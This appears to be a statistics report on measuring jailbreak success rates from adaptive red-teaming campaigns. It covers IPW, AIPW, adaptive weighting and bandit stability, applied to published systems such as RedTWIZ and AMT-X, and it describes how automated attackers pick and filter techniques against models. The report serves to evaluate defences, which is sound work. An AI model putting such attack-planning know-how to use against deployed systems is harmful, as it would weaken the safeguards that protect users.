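where $\mathbf{1}\{A_t=k\}$ equals 1 if the planner used technique $k$ and 0 otherwise. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give a short proof that this estimate is unbiased:

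1. Hold fixed everything that happened before attempt $t$. This also fixes $e_t(k)$, because the planner computes it from earlier results.
2. The planner picks technique $k$ with probability $e_t(k)$, and the attempt then succeeds with probability $p_k$. The term for attempt $t$ therefore equals $1/e_t(k)$ with probability $e_t(k)\,p_k$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $p_k$.
3. Step 2 gives the same average whatever the earlier results were. Every term averages $p_k$ over repeated campaigns, and so does the mean of all $T$ terms.

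The last step works because $T$ is fixed. The argument fails for a raw success rate because it divides by the technique's own number of attempts, which depends on the results.

The proof also requires every logged $e_t(k)$ to be above zero and to equal the probability the planner actually used. The goals must come from the same distribution throughout, and if the planner looks at the goal before choosing, $e_t(k)$ must be the probability given that goal.

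### Unbiased, but sometimes 550%

The three-attempt example from the previous section shows the drawback of this correction. Techniques X and Y have true rates of 0.2 and 0.3, and the planner tries X first and Y second. This time it gives the third attempt to the leader with probability 0.9 and to the other technique with probability 0.1, and X still counts as the leader in a tie. Y had no chance of getting the first attempt, so its IPW estimate averages only the terms for the second and third attempts.

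| IPW estimate for Y | How it comes about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y never succeeds | 0.679 |
| 0.5 | Y succeeds on its first attempt and not again | 0.233 |
| 1.06 | Y succeeds, takes the lead and succeeds again | 0.065 |
| 5 | Y fails, gets the third attempt anyway and succeeds | 0.021 |
| 5.5 | Both succeed, X leads on the tie, Y gets the third attempt anyway and succeeds | 0.002 |

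These IPW estimates average exactly 0.3, while Y's raw rate averages 0.233 under the same planner. But no single campaign can produce an IPW estimate of 0.3, and about one in eleven produces an estimate above 1. The outcomes in the two bottom rows occur in one campaign out of 44 and contribute more than a third of the average. The root mean squared error is 0.79 for IPW and 0.37 for the raw rate, so a tester with only one campaign would do better with the biased raw rate.

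### RedTWIZ's epsilon-greedy campaign

Horal and colleagues did not publish selection probabilities for their epsilon-greedy campaign, but readers can reconstruct them by assuming that one technique led throughout. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and seven techniques, the leader's probability is $0.7 + 0.3/7 = 0.743$, and each of the others has probability $0.3/7 = 0.043$. Code Completion is the obvious leader, with 147 of the 200 attempts. Weighted by inverse probability, each of its successes counts as 1.35, and each success with another technique counts as 23.3.

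If the "random alternative" that Horal and colleagues describe excludes the leader, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.05. The table gives the estimates under both readings.

| Technique | Raw rate | IPW, leader included in random pick | IPW, leader excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility Coding Exploit | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| Security Events Exploit | 89% | 93% | 80% |
| Code Completion | 86% | 85% | 90% |
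| Code Translation | 82% | 105% | 90% |
| RedTreez | 80% | 93% | 80% |
| Red-DAT | 57% | 47% | 40% |
| MRT-Ferret | 100% | 117% | 100% |
| Equal weight per technique | 82.4% | 85.4% | 75.7% |

The IPW estimate for MRT-Ferret is 117% because IPW divides successes by the expected number of attempts rather than the actual number. A planner with a selection probability of 0.043 makes 8.6 attempts in 200 on average. In this case the planner made ten, all of which succeeded, so the estimate is $10/8.57 = 1.17$. For a technique with a true rate of 85% and this selection probability, the IPW estimate has a standard error of about 31 percentage points. Most of that error comes from chance variation in the number of attempts, which is recorded exactly in the log and is unrelated to the target.

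Normalised weights remove this source of error. Instead of dividing by $T$, the analyst divides by the sum of the technique's weights:

$$\frac{\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{A_t=k\}\,Y_t/e_t(k)}{\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{A_t=k\}/e_t(k)}.$$

The normalised estimate is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so it always lies between 0% and 100%. In the RedTWIZ case, if the leader never changed, all of a technique's attempts have the same weight. The weight then cancels, and the normalised estimates equal the raw rates whichever way one reads "random alternative". The standard error for a rarely used technique falls from 31 points to about 12.

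If the leader never changed, the planner's probabilities did not depend on any result in those 200 attempts. The second stage was then an ordinary randomised experiment with unequal shares, and the raw rates needed no correction. The correction matters only if the leader changed, but in that case it can matter a great deal. Security Events Exploit succeeded in eight of nine attempts. Suppose it led briefly and made six of those attempts while leading. The normalised estimate would be 98% if its one failure came while it was leading, and 70% if the failure came at another time. The published totals are compatible with both because they do not show the order of the attempts.

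Normalising brings back some bias, since the divisor again depends on the results. The bias is small in long campaigns, where the sum of the weights stays close to $T$, but the correction helps little in very short ones. In the three-attempt example, the normalised estimate for Y averages 0.236, hardly better than the raw rate's 0.233.

### Overall rates and running predictions

The equal-weight row in the table is an estimate of a reference-mix rate. With weights $w_k$ fixed in advance, the IPW version needs only one pass through the log:

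$$\hat{\mu}_w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_{A_t}}{e_t(A_t)}\,Y_t.$$

The analyst weights each success by how often the reference mix uses the technique, divided by how often the planner used it. The same weighting applies to goals. If the campaign drew a goal with probability 0.05 and the reference mix gives it 0.10, its results count double. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate each technique's rate with normalised weights and then average the rates using $w_k$, which gives 82.4% for RedTWIZ.

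The IPW figure of 85.4% has a standard error of about nine points, twice that of the normalised average. It also depends heavily on the selection probabilities: reading "random alternative" the other way moves it by almost ten points. Augmented IPW (AIPW) reduces both problems. It starts from a prediction $\hat{m}_t(k)$ of the technique's success rate and applies the weights only to the prediction errors:

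$$\hat{p}_k^{\,\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\hat{m}_t(k) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t=k\}}{e_t(k)}\bigl(Y_t-\hat{m}_t(k)\bigr)\right].$$

The prediction may use any information from before attempt $t$, such as the technique's raw rate so far, but not the results of attempt $t$ or later attempts. A wrong prediction doesn't cause bias, because the weighted error has mean $p_k - \hat{m}_t(k)$ given the past, and adding $\hat{m}_t(k)$ gives $p_k$. If the prediction is zero, AIPW is the same as IPW.

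A good prediction lowers the variance. For a success-or-failure outcome, the variance of one term, given the past, is

$$\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{e_t(k)} + \bigl(p_k-\hat{m}_t(k)\bigr)^2\left(\frac{1}{e_t(k)}-1\right).$$

With a true rate of 85% and a selection probability of 0.043, the variance is 19.1 for IPW, 3.0 for AIPW with a perfect prediction, and 3.2 for AIPW with a prediction that is off by ten percentage points. Even a rough prediction therefore provides most of the reduction in variance. AIPW helps little with weak techniques. At a true rate of 5%, the variance is 1.16 for IPW and 1.11 for AIPW with a perfect prediction, because IPW is equivalent to AIPW with a prediction of zero, which is already close to the true rate.

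The predictions that AIPW needs can come from RedTWIZ's separate round-robin campaign on the same target. Using them lowers MRT-Ferret's estimate from 117% to 102% and raises Red-DAT's from 47% to 62%. AIPW estimates can still exceed 100%, but they vary much less. When the predictions are close to the true rates, an error in the selection probabilities has little effect. Here, the equal-weight average is 81.5% if the random pick includes the leader and 81.6% if it does not.

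### Replaying a Thompson sampling log

With epsilon-greedy selection, an analyst can work out the selection probabilities from which technique was leading at each attempt. Thompson sampling probabilities depend on every earlier result, and most systems never compute them, because the planner simply takes one random draw per technique and uses the technique with the highest draw. An analyst can still recover them by replaying the log, starting from the planner's initial distributions. For each attempt, the analyst computes every technique's chance of having the highest draw, records the chance for the technique actually used, and then updates the distributions with the attempt's result.

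If the twelve-attempt log from the start of this report had come from Thompson sampling with Beta(1,1) starting distributions, the first four steps of the replay would be:

| Attempt | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Used | Weight of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | A, success | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | B, failure | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | C, failure | 3.3 |
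| 4 | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.133 | A, failure | 1.4 |

A technique's chance of having the highest draw is $\int_0^1 f_k(x)\prod_{j\neq k}F_j(x)\,dx$, where $f_k$ is the density of its current Beta distribution and $F_j(x)$ is the chance that technique $j$'s draw falls below $x$. Simulating the draws is easier to program but can be inaccurate for small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.001, the technique has the highest draw in only about ten of 10,000 simulations, and the estimated probability is typically off by about 30%. This error carries over to the weight on that attempt. Computing the integral numerically avoids this sampling error.

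The replay must reproduce the planner as it ran, including its starting distributions, any results it had before the log begins, and any delay in updating. Horal and colleagues start from Beta(1,1), but replaying their second stage also requires the results of the 200 probing attempts and the order of all later attempts. That information is in their log, but readers have only the totals.

Weighting cannot correct the estimates for the two techniques that the Thompson sampling campaign never used. IPW gives 0% for both because there are no successes to weight. This is consistent with the proof that IPW is unbiased, because the planner would try these techniques in a few reruns, and their rare successes would get enormous weights. AIPW returns the average of its predictions, which may be sensible but is not based on evidence from the campaign.

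### Why plain IPW gives poor intervals

A textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues describe an experiment in which this assumption fails. Outcomes for two options are drawn from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half of the experiment, each option gets half of the draws on average. In the second half, the option with the higher sample mean gets each draw with probability 0.9.

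In a million simulations of this experiment, each with a million draws, the first option's sample mean was too low on average. IPW removed the bias, but even with that many draws its estimates did not follow a normal distribution, because they came from a mixture of two kinds of experiment. If the first option leads halfway through, its later results have weights of $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$ and the estimate is precise. If it trails, they have weights of 10 and the estimate is much noisier. Collecting more data doesn't remove the mixture, because the split always comes halfway through the experiment.

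Their remedy is to average the AIPW terms with unequal weights. Let $\hat{\Gamma}_t$ be the expression in square brackets in the AIPW formula. The adaptively weighted estimate is

$$\hat{p}_k^{\,h} = \frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat{\Gamma}_t}{\sum_t h_t},$$

with each $h_t$ computed from the past only. If the prediction is good, the variance of $\hat{\Gamma}_t$ is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, so the variance of the numerator is roughly proportional to $\sum_t h_t^2/e_t$. The simplest choice that makes this sum the same in every campaign is

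$$h_t = \sqrt{e_t/T},$$

since then $h_t^2/e_t = 1/T$ for every attempt and the sum is always 1. Hadad and colleagues prove that the estimate's error, divided by its estimated standard error, follows a normal distribution in long campaigns, so the usual interval becomes valid. The standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t h_t^2\,(\hat{\Gamma}_t-\hat{p}_k^{\,h})^2}}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

For the two-stage example, the table adds up the variance from each draw, given its selection probability, and shows the total as a multiple of $1/T$.

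| Estimate | Option leads at halfway | Option trails at halfway |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | 1.56 | 6.00 |
| Weights $h_t = \sqrt{e_t/T}$ | 1.46 | 3.82 |
| Sample mean | 1.43 | 3.33 |

The new weights remove over a third of the variance when the option trails, though the sample mean has even lower variance. Constant $h_t$ gives ordinary AIPW, which is unbiased but noisy. Making $h_t$ proportional to $e_t$ would minimise the variance, but with a prediction of zero the estimate becomes the number of successes divided by the expected number of attempts, which is almost the raw rate. Making $h_t$ proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$ is a compromise that allows a small bias, which vanishes in long campaigns, in return for lower variance and valid intervals.

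Hadad and colleagues also propose a less noisy scheme for Thompson sampling. They treat the sum $\sum_t h_t^2/e_t = 1$ as a budget and let $\lambda_t$ be the fraction of what remains that goes to attempt $t$. The square-root weights correspond to $\lambda_t = 1/(T-t+1)$, which divides the remainder equally among the attempts still to come. This wastes budget on a technique that the planner is abandoning, because its later attempts will be few and have huge weights. The two-point scheme therefore averages two possible futures:

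$$\lambda_t = e_t\,\frac{1}{T-t+1} + (1-e_t)\,\frac{t^{-a}}{t^{-a}+\dfrac{T^{1-a}-t^{1-a}}{1-a}}.$$

The scheme considers two possible futures. In the first, the technique is the best and the planner keeps using it, so the scheme should divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining attempts. In the second, the technique's selection probability falls like $t^{-a}$, so current attempts should get a larger share. With $a = 0.7$, attempt 100 of 1,000 would get 0.11% of the remaining budget in the first future and 0.30% in the second. The scheme uses $e_t$ as the probability of the first future because, under Thompson sampling, $e_t$ is the probability that the technique is the best given the results so far.

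The correction doesn't work if the planner abandons a technique too fast. The proof requires the probability of selecting each technique on attempt $t$ to be at least $C\,t^{-a}$, for some constants $C > 0$ and $a < 1$. Planners with the lowest possible regret break this condition because the number of times they try inferior techniques grows only logarithmically, so the probability of selecting those techniques falls about as fast as $1/t$. A planner that keeps its probabilities above a suitable floor can still have regret that shrinks as a share of the campaign, but it will have more failed attempts than the most efficient planners.

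### How the estimates perform

Hadad and colleagues tested these estimates in simulations with three options and up to 100,000 rounds. The planner used Thompson sampling with a floor of $\tfrac{1}{3}t^{-0.7}$ on each selection probability. The true means were equal in the first setting; 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in the second; and 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in the third. The outcomes included random noise of up to 1 in either direction.

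With the widest gaps, the planner soon used the worst option only as often as the floor required. That option received about 50 draws in 100,000 rounds, and the floor alone guarantees about 35. Even so, the adaptively weighted estimates had nearly normal errors, and their 95% intervals had roughly the right coverage in every setting. The two-point scheme gave smaller errors and narrower intervals than the square-root weights. Ordinary AIPW was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals.

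The sample mean often had lower mean squared error than the weighted estimates, especially when the options differed clearly. However, when the options differed little or not at all, its intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Its bias for the worst option was largest when the gaps between options were modest, because the planner typically used that option for a while and then dropped it after a run of poor results. With wide gaps, most of the worst option's draws came before the planner began to favour any option, and with no gaps, the planner often kept using it.

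For the best option, every method had negligible bias and about the right coverage in long experiments, as long as the options truly differed. A red team that wants to estimate the success rate of one clearly dominant technique, chosen in advance, therefore gains little from weighting. The choice of method matters for techniques the planner rarely tried, and therefore for any overall rate that includes them.

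A normalised version of the weighted estimate performed almost identically to the original. It averages the outcomes themselves with weights $h_t/e_t$, so it needs no prediction and always stays between 0% and 100%. With the square-root weights, each attempt counts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{e_t}$. To compare two techniques, the analyst can subtract one weighted estimate from the other and add their variances, even though both estimates come from the same campaign. In the simulations, this had more power than weighting the differences directly.

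### When adaptivity matters

These corrections are sometimes unnecessary. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, use a variant of the two-stage experiment to show when adaptivity "washes away". Two equally good options share the draws evenly at first, and then the current leader gets most of them. As the whole experiment grows, textbook intervals work if the first stage has a fixed length or takes up a shrinking share of the experiment, because the sample mean's error divided by its standard error then follows a normal distribution. The intervals don't work if the first stage is always half of the experiment.

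The difference comes from how closely the final number of draws is tied to the outcomes. When half of an option's possible data determines how much more it will get, a small count is strong evidence of a poor first half, and those poor results remain a large part of the sample. When the first stage is very short, the count depends only on a handful of early draws, which the later data outweigh. A short first stage doesn't help IPW. In the same variant, the IPW estimate is not normally distributed even when the first stage is negligible, because the later weights still depend on which option won that stage. Applying IPW to a log that didn't need it can therefore make the intervals worse.

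RedTWIZ's design, with 200 probing attempts followed by 200 adaptive ones, resembles the troublesome case if an analyst pools both stages. On Llama, six of the seven techniques had raw success rates between 79% and 93% under round-robin. With fewer than 30 attempts each, which of them leads is largely luck, so the allocation would change from rerun to rerun. On Claude, RedTreez was so far ahead that most reruns would probably favour it. The number of attempts each technique receives would then be predictable, a property called stability, and ordinary intervals would be safer. The bias formula from Wang and colleagues also assumes stability.

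Bibaut and Kallus also argue that forcing an estimate to follow a normal distribution wastes information. In a simulated comparison of two options after two batches of Thompson sampling, a plain difference in means detected real differences more often than a test with variance-stabilising weights. The plain difference is not normally distributed in this setting, but a computer can simulate its distribution.

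Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, turn this idea into a general method. To test whether a technique's true rate could be 40%, for example, the analyst simulates the whole campaign many times with that rate, using the planner's actual selection rule and estimated rates for the other techniques. If the observed raw rate falls in the extreme tails of the simulated rates, the analyst rejects 40%. The confidence interval contains every value that the test does not reject. The estimated rates for the other techniques need a small upward adjustment, because errors in them change how many attempts the simulated planner gives to the technique under study. Without this adjustment, the test rejected true values up to 12 percentage points too often in one example.

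Their simulations resemble red-team campaigns more closely than Hadad and colleagues' do, with success-or-failure outcomes, success rates of 45% to 55% and 200 to 1,600 rounds. Coverage was similar to that of the adaptively weighted estimates, and intervals for the worst option were up to 50% narrower. Each setting had only 200 simulated campaigns, so a coverage figure near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points. In a real Thompson sampling experiment on the wording of ballot measures, the method also shortened the intervals for the least popular options but slightly widened those for the best. It requires the exact selection rule but does not divide by selection probabilities, so very small probabilities do not produce enormous weights.

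### What red-teaming papers report

No published red-teaming system appears to report success rates corrected for its own selection probabilities. Systems normally divide successes by attempts, as Horal and colleagues do, and as Ziakas and colleagues do for their epsilon-greedy and UCB planners. The epsilon-greedy planner uses an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and ten attack styles. If its random pick covers all ten, each style other than the current best would have a selection probability of 0.01, so inverse probability weighting (IPW) would count one success from it as 100. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives an overall success rate for all 10,000 trials and plots rolling averages over 200 trials, which can rise entirely because the mix of attacks changes.

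The closest case is *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), which tested 70 techniques on 15 open-weight models. Several of its planners draw each technique from an explicit list of probabilities, and the paper plots how one planner's list changed during a campaign against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In its standard form, that planner, EXP3, updates its preferences by dividing each success by the probability of selecting the technique used. An IPW estimate averages these same terms. The paper nevertheless defines the attack success rate as a plain average. Its headline figure, as high as 97% on average across the models, is the rate the planner achieved, not the rate for a fixed mix of techniques.

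Their data could also show how well these corrections work on real targets. They judged about 12 million responses, roughly the number needed to run all 70 techniques on all 11,279 requests against all 15 models. With the result of every combination on file, a researcher could replay thousands of adaptive campaigns without querying a model again and compare each estimate with the true rate.

Medical statisticians have worked on adaptive allocation for much longer and have not agreed on a correction either. In the review by Song and colleagues, 23 of the 36 studies adjusted the final analysis, 12 relied on properties of the allocation design, and one used a conventional analysis with no adjustment. Of the 36 studies, 32 supported their methods with simulations, but only ten applied them to real data or a real trial. Few of the studies measured bias or coverage, so a red team cannot just adopt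 the method with the best record. It can test the candidates by simulating campaigns with its own planner, budget and plausible success rates.

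## Planners that leave no usable selection probabilities

Weighting works only if the planner leaves something to chance. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, describe an automated attacker that leaves almost nothing. It holds conversations of up to 15 turns with the target and uses one of 31 techniques on each turn. A conversation moves through up to five phases, and each technique belongs to one of them. Before every turn, the planner narrows the list:

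1. It keeps the techniques for the current phase, minus any that it has already used or ruled out in this conversation.
2. It keeps those that suit the category of harm.
3. A model rates how far the target's last reply refused, cooperated or gave something away, and the planner keeps the techniques that fit those ratings.
4. If any of the remaining techniques are on a hand-picked list for that category, it keeps only those.
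5. It takes the technique with the highest UCB1 score, which is the raw success rate plus a bonus for having few attempts.

Given the log up to that turn, this procedure can select only one technique, so that technique's selection probability is 1 and every other technique's is 0. IPW then divides the observed results by 1, which changes nothing, and it has no results from the other techniques to scale up. The exception is a planner with no earlier results, which picks with equal probability among the techniques that pass the filters. A team could log those probabilities, but they become 0 or 1 as soon as the scores differ.

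Three judge models debate each final-phase reply and vote on a checklist. A conversation counts as a success if the reply passes at least one of three critical items, and as a full success if it passes all three. Shen and colleagues ran the system three times on six targets with seven goals each. Of the 42 conversations in each run, 42, 41 and 41 succeeded, and 28, 29 and 33 fully succeeded. These totals reflect both the planner and the targets. For single techniques, the paper reports the share of successes in which each was decisive. In the third run, two techniques were each decisive in 8 of the 41 successful conversations. These shares are not divided by the number of times each technique was tried, so a technique's share rises when the planner uses it more, even if it works no better.

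### Rates that describe only the permitted situations

Dividing by attempts would not be enough either, because the filter determines when the planner uses each technique. In this invented example, the planner uses technique D only when the target is cooperating and technique E only when it is refusing.

| Technique | True rate, target cooperating | True rate, target refusing | When the planner uses it | Raw rate in a long log |
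|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 10% | Cooperating | 50% |
| E | 60% | 20% | Refusing | 20% |

E is better in both situations, but D has a far higher success rate in the log. More attempts would make these rates more precise without correcting the ranking. A tester can accurately report them as estimates of D's success rate with a cooperating target and E's with a refusing one, but ranking the techniques by them is a mistake.

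The state of the conversation probably matters a lot in AMT-X. When Shen and colleagues stopped conversations after the second phase, 12 of 42 succeeded. When they stopped after the third phase, 15 succeeded, and after the fourth, 41. Stopping earlier also removes the techniques of the later phases, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the conversation's state from that of the techniques. Each stopping point was also tested in only one run.

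AMT-X also deletes some failed attempts from the conversation. After the first two phases, if a technique scores near zero and misses its phase's objective, the system removes that turn, doesn't count it toward the turn limit, and bars the technique for the rest of the conversation. An analyst who counted attempts from the remaining turns would miss many of the worst failures. A usable log must include the deleted turns, the ratings of each reply and the list of techniques that passed the filters. The analyst can then at least compare techniques that were eligible in the same situation.

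RedTWIZ's UCB planner has no such filter, so every technique is eligible on every attempt. If the goals come from one distribution, each technique has a single success rate to estimate. The planner's selection probabilities are still all zero or one, so the analyst has only the raw success rates and needs to know whether ordinary confidence intervals around them are reliable.

### Stability

They can be, in long campaigns, if the planner is stable. Lai and Wei introduced the condition in 1982 for regression with adaptively chosen inputs, and Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, apply it to bandits. A technique is stable if its number of attempts $N_k$ settles near some non-random number $n_k^*$, in the sense that

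$$\frac{N_k}{n_k^*} \to 1 \text{ in probability}, \qquad n_k^* \to \infty,$$

as the campaign gets longer. The number $n_k^*$ may depend on the true success rates and the length of the campaign, but luck must not change it. The argument for ordinary intervals then has four steps:

1. The error of the raw rate is $\hat{p}_k - p_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{A_t = k\}(Y_t - p_k)$. The planner picks the technique before it sees the result, so every term in the sum has mean zero given the past.
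2. Divide the sum by $\sqrt{n_k^*\,p_k(1-p_k)}$. Given the past, each attempt with technique $k$ now has variance $1/n_k^*$, and the variances over the whole campaign add up to $N_k/n_k^*$.
3. Stability makes that total approach 1. A version of the central limit theorem covers sums whose terms have mean zero given the past. It says that such a sum is close to normal if the variances add up to a fixed number and no single term dominates. The second requirement holds because $n_k^*$ grows without limit.
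4. Since $N_k$ and $n_k^*$ are nearly equal, the analyst can replace the unknown $n_k^*$ with the observed $N_k$. The textbook interval $\hat{p}_k \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)/N_k}$ therefore has the right coverage in the limit.

A random number of attempts does not by itself invalidate the ordinary confidence interval. If a coin toss decided whether a technique got 50 attempts or 500, the interval would work either way, because the toss is unrelated to the results. The interval can fail when a technique's count depends on its own chance results. Stability prevents this because the count barely varies, whatever the results.

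### What the UCB theorems guarantee

Khamaru and Zhang prove that UCB is stable when its bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln T/N_k}$, where $T$ is the planned number of attempts. Their proof requires the number of techniques to be fixed, or to grow very slowly while many of them stay close to the best. Results must not have heavy tails, and success-or-failure scores never do. The gaps between techniques must also be small compared with $\sqrt{2\ln T}$, but techniques may tie for best.

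The expected counts follow from a balance. UCB always raises the count of the technique with the highest score, so in the long run all scores come out equal:

$$p_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_k^*}} \text{ is the same for every } k, \qquad \sum_k n_k^* = T.$$

In a campaign of 1,000 attempts using the techniques from the first section, about 692 attempts should go to A (true success rate 0.40), about 237 to B (0.30) and about 71 to C (0.10).

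The same balance shows how far a real campaign may stray from these numbers. Suppose the bonus is $f/\sqrt{N_k}$ and one result has standard deviation $\sigma$. If a technique's raw rate is one standard error too low, the bonus has to grow by $\sigma/\sqrt{N_k}$ to compensate, so the count $N_k$ must fall by a fraction of about $2\sigma/f$. This drop is about 25% for B in the example. In RedTWIZ, where $f$ is about 4.9, it is at most 20%, but it could reach 41% with $c = 1$ instead of 2. Since $f$ grows only with the square root of a logarithm, reducing the drop to 10% under UCB1 could take more than $10^{21}$ attempts.

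No red team will see the counts settle in that sense, but the intervals don't require it. By the formula from Wang and colleagues, the average error in RedTWIZ's setting is at most about a tenth of a standard error, which barely changes the coverage of a 95% interval. Small samples and success rates near 0% or 100% are a bigger problem for the textbook interval in this setting than adaptive selection.

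Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits*, go further and bound the coverage error for a campaign of a given length, assuming normally distributed results. The bound is too loose to use, because at 10,000 attempts it allows an error of more than 80 percentage points even if its unspecified constant is set to 1. In their simulation with two options and 10,000 draws, coverage was accurate at every confidence level they tried, but they warn that convergence to a normal distribution can be slow.

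Not every UCB planner is stable, so an analyst has to look up which bonus the planner used. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) proves that nine variants designed to minimize worst-case regret, including MOSS and KL-UCB++, are unstable. In simulations, their sample means were not normally distributed.

Epsilon-greedy, unlike standard UCB, provides selection probabilities, but its sample means may not be close to normal. Khamaru and Zhang simulated two equally good options 5,000 times and found that the sample mean was close to normal under UCB but clearly not under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A team that used epsilon-greedy should therefore use the selection probabilities, while a team that used standard UCB can usually do without them.

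Some planners learn from features that techniques share instead of treating each technique separately. LinUCB, the standard version, assumes that an action's expected result is a weighted sum of its features, estimates the weights, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Fan, Tan and Wei (2025) prove in *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* that the estimated weights are also normally distributed in the limit. Their error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the usual $T^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data instead of four times. LinUCB makes most of its attempts close to the best action, so it learns slowly about other directions in feature space. Ordinary UCB learns even more slowly about clearly inferior techniques, because the number of times it tries them grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

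The theorem requires that the planner can choose any point in a ball of feature values on every round. A red team has a finite list of techniques, and their success rates need not be a weighted sum of any features. The result makes stability plausible for feature-based planners, but it does not justify using ordinary confidence intervals for a typical red-team log.

### Thompson sampling and ties

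Thompson sampling chooses at random, and an analyst with a complete log can reconstruct the selection probabilities by replay. Readers of a published table have only totals, so their conclusions also depend on whether ordinary intervals are valid.

An extreme case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that two techniques always succeed and that the planner starts from Beta(1,1) for both. After $n_1$ attempts with the first and $n_2$ with the second, the first has the highest draw with probability

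$$\frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}.$$

Each use of a technique makes the planner more likely to choose it again. After 100 attempts, every split from 0 and 100 to 100 and 0 has the same probability, 1 in 101. If both techniques always fail, the numerator becomes $n_2+1$, so the planner tends to choose the technique it has used less, and the split stays close to even.

With noisy results, the feedback runs through the estimates. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, write out the selection probability for two options when the planner draws from normal distributions and results have variance 1:

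$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat{\mu}_1-\hat{\mu}_2}{\sqrt{1/N_1+1/N_2}}\right),$$

where $\hat{\mu}_1$ and $\hat{\mu}_2$ are the sample means and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the options are equally good, the difference on top shrinks as data accumulate, but the standard error underneath shrinks just as fast. The ratio stays as random as it was at the start. An option with bad luck keeps getting fewer draws, and the same bad luck stays in its sample mean.

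Halder, Pan and Khamaru (*Stable Thompson Sampling*, 2025) simulated 10,000 campaigns of 10,000 draws with two equally good options. Across campaigns, the first option's share of the draws looked uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in the extreme case above, and ordinary confidence intervals contained the true mean too rarely. When one option was better by one standard deviation, the number of draws each option received became stable across campaigns.

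Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that this pattern holds generally for planners that draw from normal distributions. An option is stable if it is inferior or the only best one, and unstable if it ties for best. The paper also gives the distribution of the error in units of its standard error. For two tied options, the middle 95% runs from −2.57 to 1.90, compared with −1.96 to 1.96 for a normal distribution. By interpolation between the published percentiles, a nominal 95% interval covers the true mean about 90% of the time. Of the roughly 10 intervals in 100 that miss, between seven and eight lie entirely below the true mean, which makes a red team's target look safer than it is.

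Exact ties are rare, but in short campaigns near ties are indistinguishable from them. If two techniques each have a success rate around 50% and get 100 attempts, the standard error of the difference is seven points, so a true gap of three points shifts the ratio above by only 0.4. RedTWIZ's Thompson sampling campaign on Llama probably involved such near ties. On Claude, RedTreez was far ahead, so its raw rate of 71%, with an ordinary interval of about six points either way, is much easier to defend.

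### Repairing the planner or the interval

Halder and colleagues make the planner less sensitive to small differences by giving each normal draw a variance of $\gamma/N_k$ instead of $1/N_k$, where $\gamma$ grows slowly with the length of the campaign. The extra randomness outweighs the chance errors in the estimates, so tied options get nearly equal shares. Their proof first covered two options and now covers any number, provided that at most two tie for best. Yan and Zhong remove that limit and allow $\gamma$ to grow more slowly.

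Yan and Zhong also analyse a second repair, which leaves the variance unchanged but adds an optimism bonus of $\sqrt{2\beta\ln T/N_k}$ to each draw, with $\beta$ growing slowly. The bonus is larger for options with fewer attempts, so it evens out the shares of attempts, much as in UCB. After either repair, ordinary sample means and intervals are valid in the limit, without weights.

Both repairs increase regret, by a factor of at most about $\gamma$ or $\beta$. In practice these factors are not close to 1, although Halder and colleagues call the increase modest because regret rises by only a logarithmic factor, and Yan and Zhong call it mild because their conditions let the factors grow as slowly as one likes. Halder and colleagues ran a simulation of 10,000 draws from four options with means of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and their setting makes $\gamma$ about 9.7. By Yan and Zhong's long-run formula,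 the third option then gets about 540 draws, against 74 under standard Thompson sampling, and total regret rises from about 55 to about 400. A regret of 400 is still only 4% of the total reward expected from always choosing the best option. The additional draws also help measurement, because they go to the options about which the log would otherwise contain the least data.

Yan and Zhong simulated 5,000 campaigns per setting, with six options, three of them tied for best. Coverage stayed clearly below 95% for standard Thompson sampling at every campaign length, but came close to 95% for both repaired versions. The repairs increased regret by less than the theoretical bounds suggest. In a separate test of whether one option beats another, the repaired versions raised fewer false alarms and detected more of the real differences.

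For a campaign that has already run, Han proposes changing the interval instead. With two tied options, it should extend from 1.90 standard errors below the sample mean to 2.57 above. (The paper's formula reverses these numbers, but the estimates tend to be too low, so the longer side should be the upper one.) The exact values depend on how many options tie, which the analyst does not know, but they vary little for two to six tied options. An interval from 1.96 standard errors below to 2.57 above is wide enough for all of those cases and for a sole winner. In RedTWIZ's Llama campaign, Code Completion succeeded in 105 of 121 attempts, which gives an ordinary interval of 81% to 93% and an adjusted one of 81% to 95%.

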